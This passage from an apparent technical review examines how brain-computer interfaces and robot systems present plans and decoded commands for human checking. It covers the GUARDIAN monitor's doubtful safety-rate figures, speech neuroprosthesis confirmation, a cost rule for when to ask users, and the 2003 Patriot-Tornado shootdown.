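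In the example above, the entropy is 0.88, so the arm halts. But the entropy check can miss an ambiguous output. If the decoder gives grasp 50%, release 50% and the other two commands 0%, the mixed probabilities are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, and the entropy is 0.73. The arm may proceed, even though the user is as likely to want to drop the cup as to hold it, according to the decoder's output. Requiring the most probable command to have a clear lead over the second would catch this case.

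Averaging the artefact measure across electrodes can also hide a local problem. With 22 electrodes, two readings 20 standard deviations above normal would raise the average by only 1.8. Kim and Parker Jones mention using the highest reading with a suitable threshold instead, but found that the average worked well.

If the signal passes, GUARDIAN turns the command into a symbolic goal, and a planning program looks for steps that achieve it. The plan is written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which each action has preconditions and effects. To grasp an item, for example, the arm must be at the item's location with an empty hand, and afterwards it is holding the item. GUARDIAN then applies its logical checks of reach, arm configuration and the order of actions, and the arm stays idle if any check fails.

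A formal plan is reliable only if its description of the world is accurate. In the PDDL description printed in the paper's appendix, the "move" action adds the arm's new location without deleting the old one. After going to the counter and then the shelf, the arm counts as being in both places. The faulty plan in the table above would therefore satisfy every precondition, including the one for grasping a cup on the counter while the arm is at the shelf. This is easy to fix once someone notices it, but the planning program would never report it as an error.

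GUARDIAN's most useful feature for a user may be that it can link each halt to a cause. The user needs to respond differently to "signal unclear, try again", "relax your jaw" and "the cup is out of reach". If the display showed only "halted", the user would have to guess the cause and might try harder to get a cup that the arm could not reach.

### Does the "safety rate" hold up?

Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN on existing EEG recordings from nine healthy people. Their four decoders were right 27% to 46% of the time, but the paper reports a "safety rate" of 94% to 97%. This is the share of GUARDIAN's decisions that either halted a wrong command or let a right one through.

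For EEGNet, the decoder was right 46% of the time, GUARDIAN halted 52.3% of commands, and the safety rate was 94.2%. Those three figures are enough to work out what must have happened to every 100 commands:

| | Let through | Halted |
|---|---|---|
| Right commands (46) | 44 | 2 |
| Wrong commands (54) | 4 | 50 |

GUARDIAN would have had to halt 93% of the wrong commands and only 4% of the right ones, which is a signal detection sensitivity (d') of about 3.2. Participants in Mercado's vehicle-planning experiment reached about 2.1 with the fullest display, and they had messages from headquarters to compare with the plan.

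GUARDIAN had no obvious source for such good information. The entropy check caused the most halts, but it depends on the decoder's confidence, and EEGNet's confidence had almost no relation to its accuracy. Outputs with an average confidence of 35% were right 53% of the time, those at 55% were right 43%, and those at 93% were right 51%. Checks for muscle activity and rapid switching might add some information, but they caused far fewer halts. The logical checks cannot determine which hand a person in a recording imagined moving.

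If the halts had no relation to whether the commands were right, GUARDIAN would have halted 52.3% of the wrong commands and let 47.7% of the right ones through. Its safety rate would then have been about 50%.

Other results in the paper are far below 94.2%. In one table, a confidence threshold alone decides whether to halt the arm. For EEGNet, the safety rate rises from 44.4% with no halts to a maximum of 56.7%, which is no better than halting every command. Another table reports 78.2% for a confidence-only monitor with the same decoder, and the paper does not explain the difference. In a test with added noise, the baseline safety rate for clean signals was 36.5%, which is also hard to reconcile with 94.2%.

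There is a further problem with the settings for the Riemannian decoder, which compares patterns of correlation between electrodes. The paper gives its α as 0.5. Even if the decoder assigned 100% probability to one command, the mixed probabilities would be 62.5% for that command and 12.5% for each of the other three, with an entropy of 0.77. This is above the limit of 0.75, so GUARDIAN should have halted every command, but the paper reports that it halted 68.1%.

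The 94% figure therefore needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. Even if it is correct, "safety rate" is a misleading name, because about 8% of the actions the arm carried out for EEGNet's user would be unintended. Over four actions, enough to move one cup, the chance of at least one unintended movement would be about 28%.

Halting a bad decoder also raises the safety rate. The decoder with the lowest accuracy, 27%, had the highest safety rate, 97%. A monitor that never let that decoder move the arm would score 73%. Two separate figures would be more informative: the share of executed actions that the user did not intend, and the share of correct commands that the monitor blocked.

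Because these tests used recordings, they cannot show how a user would react to the halts. With EEGNet, more than half of all commands would end in a halt. The user might respond by tensing up or imagining the movement differently, and either could change the signals that GUARDIAN checks.

### Text that sets what each brain state means

A decoder that can distinguish only four brain states can normally give a robot only four commands. In *Brain-Language-Action (BLA) Models*, Plashchinsky (2026) proposes using text instructions to change what each state means. For example, imagining a left-hand movement makes a drone fly forward under one instruction and climb under another. Four states can be matched to different actions from a set of seven in 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 ways.

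A neural network converts 3.5 seconds of EEG into five lists of numbers. A small language model takes these and the text and produces three tokens, one each for horizontal movement, turning and vertical movement. Each token can be negative, neutral or positive. For example, "forward" is positive for horizontal movement and neutral for the other two, and "hover" is neutral for all three.

The models got 90.4% of tokens right on average, but a drone command is right only if all three of its tokens are. Confusing "forward" with "hover" gets one token wrong, while confusing it with "climb" gets two wrong. If mistakes spread evenly over all the possible confusions, a wrong command contains 1.57 wrong tokens on average. An error rate of 9.6% per token means an average of 0.288 wrong tokens per command. Dividing 0.288 by 1.57 gives 0.18, so about 18% of commands would be wrong and 82% right.

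The token score looks high partly because 15 of the 21 tokens across the seven actions are neutral. A program that ignored the EEG and always answered "hover" would get 71% of tokens right but only one in seven commands.

The language model also probably didn't contribute much to the accuracy. Before it was added, the EEG network identified the correct brain state 78.6% of the time in the same four people. By the same calculation, a simple lookup table converting those states into drone commands would have gotten about 89% of the tokens right. Plashchinsky chose the four people with the best EEG results out of nine. The other five averaged about 50% on the four brain states.

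A carer can read "left hand means forward" and see what rule the system is using, which nobody can do with a list of network weights. A rule written as text also introduces a new kind of error, because the user may forget that it has changed. If left-hand movement now means "climb", a user who imagines it to go forward will make the drone climb, even though every part of the system worked. The display should therefore keep the current rule in view.

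A lookup table would be easier to check than the language model. It could show the decoded state and the resulting command separately, as in "left hand, so forward". If the user had imagined moving their feet, they would know that the decoder had misread the signal. In the BLA design, one model takes both the EEG features and the text and outputs only the command, so a user could not tell a misread signal from a misapplied rule. A language model may be more useful for instructions that a table cannot represent, but these experiments did not test any.

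### Decoding the goal once

If the brain signal supplies a goal and the robot works out the movements, the user can check that one goal instead of a stream of corrections. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings from electrodes in the brains of monkeys reaching for targets. Software read the direction of the intended reach once. A simulated robot arm then used its cameras to find the coloured cube in that direction and pick it up.

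The researchers wanted to make sure that the robot's success depended on the brain signal. Each scene had three cubes, and during training the robot saw each arrangement with each cube as the target, so the picture alone gave it a one in three chance of choosing correctly. They also swapped in brain recordings for the wrong direction. In the 16 test scenes with another cube in that direction, the robot followed the swapped signal 13 times and lifted nothing the other three times.

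This is strong evidence that the signal determined which object the robot fetched. It also shows that after a decoding error, the robot still works properly but fetches the wrong object. If a system reads the goal only once, the error lasts for the whole task unless someone stops it.

The robot picked up the right cube in 91 of 132 scenes when the researchers gave it a simple label for one of seven directions, and in 107 when they gave it a code of 128 numbers taken from the network that read the brain activity. A person can check a label such as "upper left" but not the 128 numbers, so this might look like a choice between performance and checkability.

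A further test suggests that a system can give the user a label to check and still keep the code's higher success rate. The researchers replaced each trial's code with the average code for its decoded direction, which contains no more information about the goal than the label does. On 102 scenes, the robot succeeded 83 times with the average code, 80 times with the full code and 70 times with the label. A system could therefore show the user the label, wait for approval and then send the robot the average code for that label.

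The label still needs translating for the user. NI-ACT decodes only a direction, and the robot's control software receives no names or positions of objects. For the system to ask "Pick up the red cube?", a designer would have to add a program that works out which cube lies in the decoded direction. If that program and the robot's vision system selected different cubes, the robot could pick up a cube the user had not approved.

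There may be time to ask before any movement begins. In a second monkey, the researchers used only the half-second of brain activity before the cue to move. The robot approached the right cube in 29 of 30 scenes and lifted it in 20. The results also depended on which brain area the signals came from. In another experiment, barriers often forced the monkey to start its reach in a different direction from the target. Signals from the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, led to successful grasps in 102 of 132 scenes, compared with 70 for the primary motor cortex over the same period.

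None of this tests whether people find goals easier to check. The brain recordings and robot scenes came from separate sources, the monkeys never saw the robot, and the researchers made no comparison with continuous control. The decoders also became less accurate on new days until the researchers gave them a few fresh examples.

### Approving a plan to take apart a battery

People have tried approving plans in a simpler setting, where they type their requests instead of using a decoder. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which two robot arms take apart an electric car battery. A user types something like "remove the left cell", and the system lists the parts to remove in order, including parts the user did not mention but that have to come off first, such as screws.

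The system finds the parts with a camera and describes them in text. A language model writes up to six candidate lists, and the same model with different instructions selects one that follows the rules. A simple program then deletes any item whose name and position do not appear word for word in the scene description.

That last program takes about a fifth of a second and reliably removes nonexistent parts from the language model's output, but it cannot detect a real part that the user didn't ask for. In tests on 600 typed requests, the full system got the whole sequence right 82.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% without this program and 76.1% for a single run of the language model. The average planning time rose from about 6 seconds for the single run to 33 seconds for the full system.

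In the pilot study, seven people with no experience of controlling robots each typed two requests, one for each arm. They read the resulting lists and pressed "Go" if the lists matched what they wanted. The participants judged that all 14 lists matched. They took an average of 198 seconds to press "Go", and rated their workload at 15 out of 100 on the NASA Task Load Index.

An expert who entered the coordinates of three parts by hand took 300 seconds on average. The researchers present this figure only as context, because the expert did a different job and did not use the same interface. They also did not test another interface with the same participants, so the study cannot show whether the approval step kept the workload low or typing two short requests was simply easy.

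The pilot also does not show whether people would catch a wrong plan, because every plan was correct. At the larger test's 82.4% success rate, 14 requests would produce two or three wrong plans on average, with about a 7% chance of none. The participants may have been lucky or made easier requests. A useful follow-up would plant a few wrong lists, such as one that removes the right-hand cell instead of the left, and count how many people press "Go".

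The text checks also leave out geometry. They can confirm that the screws come before the cell, but not that an arm can reach the screws or grip the cell. Erdogan and colleagues plan to add geometric checks and to show the user a small example of what would go wrong. For now, a person could approve a list whose text is correct but which the arm cannot carry out.

### Words, pictures and formal logic

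A system can present the same plan in several forms, and each makes some mistakes easier to notice than others:

| Form | What it makes clear | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The goal, the order of steps and anything the robot must avoid | Which physical object a word refers to |
| Picture of the target | The exact object and place | The order of steps and any conditions |
| Formal logic | Exact order and prohibitions, which a program can check | Whether the goal is the one the user wanted |

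Quartey's thesis describes a system called LIMP that uses all three. A language model translates a request into temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and in what order. For the cup, the formula would be:

F(near[cup] & F(pick[cup] & F(near[shelf] & F(release[cup, shelf]))))

F means "at some point from now on", and an F nested inside another describes a step that must follow. The robot must get near the cup, then pick it up, then get near the shelf, then release the cup there. A planning program can search for movements that satisfy the formula, including any rule about places to avoid.

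Few users could check the formula, so LIMP translates it back into English. It first lists the objects it has identified, then the subgoals in order, and the user checks each list against what they intended. If either list doesn't match, the user can explain the mistake, and the language model writes a new formula.

LIMP produces the English with fixed rules instead of a language model, so the result is clumsy. In one example, the robot has to fetch a toy, and the first subgoal includes the condition that it should "not have picked up the [green_plush_toy]". But the sentence always corresponds to the formula. A language model might write something smoother, such as "I'll fetch the toy", and leave out a condition that the user would have wanted to correct.

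Formal logic does not guarantee that a robot will do what the user wants because, as Quartey points out, its plan can satisfy the wrong specification. LIMP did less well on requests with unstated preferences, such as when a user mentioned a fondness for fruit and then asked for "something I would like". If the language model chooses the wrong object, the planning program ensures that the robot fetches it. The main evaluation scored LIMP's first translations of 150 requests, before any user had corrected them, so it does not measure how often people notice a wrong restatement.

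A person can approve a correctly worded instruction and the system can still do the wrong thing. If the vision software has labelled a jug as a cup, a person who wants the cup moved will say yes to "Put the cup on the shelf?" and the arm will move the jug. Quartey reports that such mislabelling was the main source of error when LIMP located objects.

Phrases about position are risky too. LIMP computes "left of" and "in front of" from a fixed point in its map, and a user on the other side of the table may mean the opposite. A picture with the object outlined would expose both problems. Outlines also helped people steer the joystick-controlled arm that Belsare and colleagues tested.

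The picture should come from a live camera if possible. LIMP shows users a 3D view of where it has located each object, and another system in the thesis can draw a realistic image of the room as it should look after the robot has acted. Such an image is drawn from the robot's stored model, so if the model has the cup in the wrong place, the image will too, however convincing it looks.

Someone has to decide how many steps an instruction should include, whatever its form. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) describes an interface that shortens a person's own list of instructions by removing steps that later ones imply. For example, delivering medicine to a doctor implies picking it up and finding the doctor, so only the delivery remains. The user can put back any step that matters to them and say whether they care about a particular action or only its result.

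In the cup example, this would shorten four steps to "Put the cup on the shelf?", which suits a user who reads slowly or answers through a decoder. The shorter question is safe only if a program has checked the omitted steps. It would also hide details the user might care about, such as a route that takes the cup over a laptop.

The words also have to be in a language the user reads well. *ReLI* (Nwankwo and Özdenizci, 2025) describes a robot interface tested with instructions in more than 140 languages. The interface reports results in the language the user chose. It also asks for approval before a robot carries out a plan with several steps, and discards the plan if the user does not approve.

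Most users of a robotic arm would probably do best with a picture and a short sentence together, while the formal plan goes only to the checking program. The screen could show a live view of the kitchen, with an outline around the cup and a mark on the shelf, above the words "Put this cup here?" A user who cannot see the screen would need a more detailed sentence, such as "Put the blue cup next to the kettle on the top shelf?"

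## When should the system act, ask for confirmation or stop?

A system should ask for confirmation when the harm a person would prevent by catching its errors outweighs the time and attention the question takes. It should act without asking if a mistake would do little harm or is very unlikely. It should stop only if waiting does less harm than either acting or asking. A person can easily answer "Put this cup here?" once a day but can't confirm each of the 10,000 words they speak daily through a decoder.

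### When a question is worth its cost

Four quantities determine whether to ask:

- p is the probability that the output is right.
- W is the cost of a wrong action.
- a is the cost of asking.
- q is the chance that the person notices an error when asked.

If the system acts at once, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it asks, the person always pays a, and some errors still get through, so the expected cost is a + (1 − p)(1 − q)W. Asking is therefore cheaper when

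(1 − p)qW > a

or, rearranged, when

p < 1 − a/(qW)

Suppose a wrong action is 50 times as bad as asking a question. If the user notices nine errors in ten (q = 0.9), the system should ask whenever p, the probability that its action is right, is below about 0.98. Users who have nearly always answered yes may start approving without checking. If this habitual approval lowers q to 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.93.

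| Probability that the output is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking, q = 0.9 | Cost of asking, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 3.5 | 18.5 |

At p = 0.95, asking an attentive user halves the expected loss, but asking a user who approves by habit leads to a greater loss than acting without asking. This is a reason to ask the habitual user less often, because that user catches few errors when asked, even though the errors are just as harmful. At p = 0.80, the expected loss with the habitual user is four times that with the attentive user, so a designer gains more by raising q than by adjusting the threshold. Asking too often can also lower q, because each unnecessary question gives the user practice in saying yes.

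The rule assumes that users never reject a correct output. If they reject one correct output in ten, with a penalty of 5 units for each rejection, the first threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.97.

The stakes affect the threshold more. With q at 0.9, the threshold is 0.78 if a wrong action does 5 units of harm and 0.9998 if it does 5,000. To show with 95% confidence that a system is that reliable, engineers would need about 13,500 outputs in a row without an error. For a weapon strike or a large drug dose, the system should therefore always ask for confirmation, and designers should focus on helping the person check the action well. GUARDIAN's fixed halt limits do not account for the stakes, so they are the same for a misplaced block and a spilled kettle.

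The rule fails when a decoder is overconfident, because the software uses the decoder's reported confidence as p. Suppose a decoder outputs a confidence of 99% but is right 80% of the time. The system acts without asking, with an expected loss of 10 units, when asking an attentive user would have reduced it to 2. Lowering the threshold makes this worse, and raising it to 0.995 would help only until the decoder outputs 99.9%. Designers should replace the reported confidence with the decoder's measured accuracy at that confidence level. For EEGNet, which was right about half the time even when its confidence was above 90%, this would mean asking about every command.

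### When stopping does harm

Stopping also carries a loss, which can be compared with the others in the table. At p = 0.50 with a habitual user, the loss is 18.5 units for asking and 25 for acting. The system should stop if the loss from stopping is 10, but ask if it is 30. At 30, even acting would be better than stopping.

Designers have to decide in advance what "stop" means in each situation, because halting in place can be dangerous. A drone that waits for an answer uses up the battery it needs to fly home, and a robotic arm that freezes can leave a cup of hot tea above the user's lap. The safe action may be to fly to a clear landing site or lower the cup to the table. A system that stops because its signal is unclear can't rely on that same signal to choose what to do next.

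Nagarajan proposes a supervisory layer for brain-computer interfaces that chooses between three modes. It acts fast when the evidence is strong and the stakes are low. When it is moderately uncertain, it shows alternatives or asks for a light confirmation. When uncertainty or stakes are high, it requires explicit confirmation, abstains or returns control to the user. The layer also accounts for the user's fatigue and goals, which affect a and W. Nagarajan gives no numbers for when to switch between modes. Returning control also helps only if the user has another way to act, which a paralysed person who relies on a decoder to move the arm may not have.

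### How one man checks his sentences

Speech implants provide the best record of how confirmation works in daily life. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), whose speech strangers could not understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. When he tries to talk, a decoder estimates the sounds, and language models turn them into words on a screen.

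The 2024 system ended a sentence after six seconds without detected speech, or earlier if the participant looked at an on-screen button. The computer then read the sentence aloud in a voice modelled on his own from before the disease. He could use his eyes to mark it as right or wrong and to spell out words the decoder had missed. In the last five test sessions, which used prompted sentences, the decoder got 2.5% of words wrong at 31.6 words per minute. In conversation, it got 3.7% wrong across 925 sentences whose intended wording the researchers could establish, partly by asking him.

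The same man then used an improved system at home without researchers present. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he produced 183,060 sentences over 19 months, at an average of 56 words per minute. He can correct each sentence and rate it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. He then chooses whether to have the computer say it aloud or type it into another program. Other people in the room may already have read the words on the screen, but an email isn't sent until he chooses to send it.

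He judged 53.3% of sentences completely right without correction, and corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% mostly correct, which leaves about 8% incorrect. He counted even "cat" for "cats" as an error. "Mostly correct" meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right, and such a sentence can still mislead. For example, a listener could easily take the mostly correct sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as intended.

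Only about half the sentences were perfect because small word errors add up. If 97.5% of words are right and errors are independent, an 11-word sentence is completely right 76% of the time. If the user releases whole sentences, p in the rule has to refer to the whole sentence. With p at 0.53 and q at 0.9, a check is worthwhile whenever the harm from a wrong sentence is more than about 2.4 times the burden of the check. A glance at a button takes half a second to a second, so checking is almost always worthwhile for him.

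Correcting a sentence takes much longer than checking it. In *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026) describe developing the correction screen with the man who used it. At first, he had to say the whole sentence again. Later versions offered alternative sentences, then alternative words as well. The final version put both on one screen, where he could also add, delete or type words.

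| Correction screen | Average time per attempt | Sentences fully right afterwards | Time per fully right sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative sentences | 19 seconds | 40% | 48 seconds |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 34 seconds | 41% | 83 seconds |
| Both on one screen, with more editing tools | 62 seconds | 59% | 105 seconds |

The last column, which divides the time by the success rate, shows that the time spent per fully corrected sentence rose as the tools improved. Peracha and colleagues conclude that he found the final screen worthwhile and put accuracy before speed. This is plausible because he was free to skip corrections, but he may also have used the better tools on harder sentences. He could have said almost 60 more words in 62 seconds.

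He therefore corrects selectively, and fully corrected just over a quarter of the imperfect sentences. Peracha and colleagues note that a mostly correct sentence is often enough in conversation, while a report or message may need to be exact, so in the rule W is higher for the report. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), he explains that he usually skips sentences that the decoder has got completely wrong. He also turns the rating step off three or four times a week, either because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to talk quickly in an emergency.

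An emergency makes a wrong sentence more harmful, which would favour checking, but it also makes delay more harmful. By his own account, the decoder also works worst on utterances of about three words or fewer, because they give it little context. Emergency calls such as "Help me" and "Stop" are that short. Peracha and colleagues added a horn button to attract attention without needing the decoder to get any words right.

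This user seems to have avoided approving sentences out of habit, perhaps because so many contain errors. The researchers also told him that his ratings help to recalibrate the decoder, and he says he has checked every sentence with a single mistake since they explained how important this was. The system trains on sentences he marks as correct, so approving them without reading would train it on its own mistakes. He enters his ratings with his eyes, so a fault in the speech decoder can't corrupt them. He estimates that he selects the wrong rating by accident less than 1% of the time, but nobody can verify his ratings independently.

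### Checking before release, or speaking at once

The check slows conversation. At 56 words per minute, an average sentence takes him about 11 seconds. If he lets the six-second limit run out, the listener waits those six seconds plus the final processing time, which is a median of 1.8 seconds with the newer decoder and 5.2 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. Pressing the "Done" button avoids the six-second wait but not the processing, during which the language models re-evaluate the whole sentence.

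Streaming speech, which Yang and colleagues list among recent advances, produces sound while the user is still trying to talk. The home system displays provisional words within about a quarter of a second. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that delayed or inconsistent feedback can disturb a user's control, so immediate sound may help the speaker as well as the listener.

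With streaming speech, however, the listener hears an error before the user can correct it, and before the later words that might have helped a language model fix it have arrived. This matters little in a chat with a friend, because the user can add "no, the drawer". That correction passes through the same decoder and could be wrong too, but the friend can ask again. A voice assistant that receives "transfer nine hundred pounds" instead of "five hundred" may make the payment before the user can correct it.

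Streaming is therefore better suited to conversation with people, while checking before release is better suited to messages, purchases and instructions to machines. A system could offer both, but its display would need to clearly show which mode is on. Otherwise, a user might say a sentence aloud while drafting it, believing it was still private.

### When the user isn't trying to communicate

A speech decoder must detect that the user wants to speak before it can decode the words correctly. It can confuse an attempt to speak with the brain's response to someone else's voice. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, recorded brain activity from the speech area of five epilepsy patients. Decoders trained on syllables the patients spoke could produce false activations when the patients only listened to syllables. A classifier could distinguish hearing,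 speaking and rest with high accuracy, so training on all three may reduce the problem. The researchers warn that many false outputs could lead carers to disregard the device.

False activations can be avoided. In *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, a speech implant user alternated between attempting to say words and reading an article or listening to a podcast. A system that verified each detected attempt made only one false detection, which coincided with a laugh.

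Deciding whether to act is harder when the user is asleep. Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026), in *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, studied a woman who could no longer speak or move her limbs. Her implant detected attempted finger movements, which she used as mouse clicks. When they ran her daytime decoder on recordings from 17 nights, it produced 245 unintended clicks an hour. The decoder worked well by day, but her signals changed at night and she was hardly ever trying to click, so almost any detected click would be false. Daytime accuracy is therefore the wrong value of p for a sleeping user.

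The team built a night mode that let the patient call a carer. It could not show her a question on a screen, because carers taped her eyes shut at night to protect her eyes. To call, she tried to move her hand during one four-second ventilator cycle, rested during the next, and repeated this at least 11 times, for about a minute and a half. A sleeping brain is unlikely to produce that pattern by chance, so the call needed no separate confirmation.

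Carers logged 337 nights, with false calls on 8% of them and missed calls on 15%. The nightly averages imply about 450 successful calls and 120 missed ones, so roughly one attempt in five failed. When the researchers reduced the required repetitions from 11 to 10, there were two false calls the next night, and the user chose to go back to 11.

Her choice shows that she highly valued undisturbed sleep for herself and her carers. But *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that she used night calls for needs such as medication and suctioning of her airway. A missed call for suctioning could be dangerous, and a cautious design, which stays silent unless the signal is clear, causes such misses. Someone in her position also needs a separate safeguard, such as an alarm that responds to breathing, because no threshold on one noisy signal can prevent both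 false alarms and missed calls.

A decoder might also pick up inner speech, the silent voice in which many people think, and release words the user never meant to share. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with implants. Inner speech produced neural patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could recognise some inner speech, and the researchers could decode rising numbers when participants silently counted shapes.

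Deliberate inner speech appeals to users because it takes less effort than trying to move the mouth. In real-time tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got between 26% and 54% of words wrong. To avoid decoding private thoughts, Kunz and colleagues tested a keyword that the user says silently to unlock decoding. In one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword or correctly stayed locked 98.75% of the time (confidence interval 93.2% to almost 100%), which corresponds to one mistake in 80 tests.

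A keyword takes little effort because the user gives it once and can then speak several sentences. It confirms that the user wants to communicate, but not that the decoded words are right. Because a quarter or more of those words are wrong, each sentence would still need a check. The test was also short compared with a day of thinking. If the keyword lock opened by mistake once in 1,000 silent phrases, it would open by mistake five times a day for a person who thought 5,000 phrases. A visible or audible sign that decoding is on would let the user know to close the lock.

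For systems that use attempted speech, the researchers trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This greatly reduced unwanted output on recorded data without making attempted speech harder to decode, but they have not yet tested it in real time.

### A brain signal for "that's wrong"

When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response called an error-related potential, which EEG can pick up. If software could recognise it reliably, users could veto a wrong action without pressing a button or answering a question.

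In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019), 15 people steered a robotic arm towards a target with their right hand. In 30% of trials, the arm unexpectedly stopped responding to their movements. If the software then detected an error-related potential, they regained control and could finish. On average, the software detected 70% of the errors and gave false alarms 13.2% of the time.

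An automatic veto with those rates would mostly stop correct actions if errors were rare. If 5 of every 100 actions were wrong and the rates applied to each action, the veto would stop 3.5 wrong actions and about 12.5 right ones, so nearly four in five vetoes would be mistaken.

The signal is more useful as a reason to ask. If a question costs 1 unit, a wrong action costs 50 and q is 0.9, the rule requires a question before every action that is 95% likely to be right. The system could instead outline the chosen cup, watch for an error-related potential, and ask only if it detects one. It would then ask about 16 questions per 100 actions instead of 100. The expected cost per 100 actions would be about 109 units, compared with 125 for asking every time and 250 for never asking. The reduction from 125 is small because the 1.5 wrong actions that the system fails to detect account for most of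 the 109 units. If a wrong action cost 100 units, asking every time would have the lower expected cost.

These figures may be optimistic for real use. An arm that suddenly stops obeying is an obvious error, while a smooth movement towards the wrong cup may produce a weaker or later response. A user who isn't looking won't produce one at all, so the method fails when the user is inattentive, just as an ordinary question would. If the system waits for the response to the movement itself, the arm will already have started moving.

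In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), a robot used the user's error-related potentials as feedback to learn which action went with which hand gesture. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies from the previous nine years, all in laboratories. In one project it describes, a robot chose where to drill, and an error-related potential prompted the person to correct the choice with a hand gesture. The signal is fast but unreliable, so asking for a slower, more deliberate response means that a false alarm leads to an unnecessary gesture rather than a cancelled action.

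### Four drones with questions

The operator of four drones faces the same rule with a higher a, because every question competes with the others. Suppose each question takes ten seconds to check and questions arrive at random. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator can start on a new one:

| Questions per minute | Share of time spent on questions | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
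| 3 | 50% | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

One extra question a minute barely affects an operator with time to spare but greatly affects one who is almost fully occupied. A drone that decides whether to ask based only on its own confidence doesn't account for the operator's workload. Software for the whole fleet should therefore count the questions already waiting and raise the threshold for asking as the queue grows.

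Interruption also raises a, the burden of asking a question. If a message from drone 3 appears while the operator is studying a thermal image from drone 1, the operator may have to start on the image again, or may forget to go back to it. If this triples a, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.93, the same as when habitual approval cuts q to a third. The software can reduce interruptions by holding less urgent questions until the operator finishes a decision, but habitual approval calls for fewer questions, or questions that are harder to answer without looking.

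Questions also need a default in case the operator doesn't answer in time. For an optional detour, the system could ask, "Circle roof? Stays on search line if no answer in 20 s". If a drone is low on battery, the default should be to fly home, because it could crash while waiting for an answer. The system should never treat silence as permission for an action that can't be undone, such as dropping a load near people.

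Suppose 99% of proposals are right and the drones make four a minute. The operator says yes for an average of 25 minutes between errors, and may start to press the button as soon as a message appears. A forced pause gives the operator time to look but also lengthens the queue. The drone could instead send a thermal image with the question "Person, tank or can't tell?", which the operator can't answer sensibly without looking at the image. This takes longer than pressing yes, so it is only worth using where W is high. The software could group low-stakes decisions, such as continuing along a search line, into one approval request or make them without confirmation.

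An organisation can estimate q by planting simulated errors in routine work. Ten are enough to distinguish an operator who catches about nine from one who catches about three. If q is 0.3, the organisation shouldn't treat the operator's approval as a strong safeguard. For an action with W = 50 that is 80% likely to be right, that operator's review would still leave a 14% chance of a wrong action.

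## What do military failures and safety rules show about explanations in use?

In several well-documented military failures, a truthful account of how the system reached its output would probably not have exposed the mistake. The operators needed either facts the system didn't have, such as an aircraft's identification code or a recent photograph, or warnings about known faults that nobody had passed on. The main European and US safety rules call for interfaces and information that operators can understand, but none requires operators to show they can catch a set share of wrong outputs.

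### The Tornado that Patriot took for a missile

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

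The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent a radio request for identification and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Several pieces of information might have made them doubt the symbol:

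| Missing information | Why the crew did not have it |
|---|---|
| The wider picture of aircraft in the area | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| A check in Mode 1, an unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| The fault in the Tornado's identification equipment | The aircrew did not know about it either |
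| How to recognise a false alarm | Training had concentrated on general types of threat |
| The Tornado's next change of course | Crews learned to fire early |

The inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered many designs from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado matched these criteria as it began its descent to base. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

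If the screen had explained the symbol with "Anti-radiation missile: flight path matches, no identification reply", both reasons would have been true, and both would have made firing seem more justified. A more useful message, using Mode 4 for the encrypted code, would have been "No reply in Mode 4. Mode 1 not checked, codes missing". The crew would then have known that the lack of a reply was weaker evidence than it seemed.

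Even that might not have saved the aircraft. The inquiry thought a power failure in the Tornado's equipment most likely caused the silence, and such a failure might have disabled both modes. The crew also could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had little chance of getting a second opinion within a minute.

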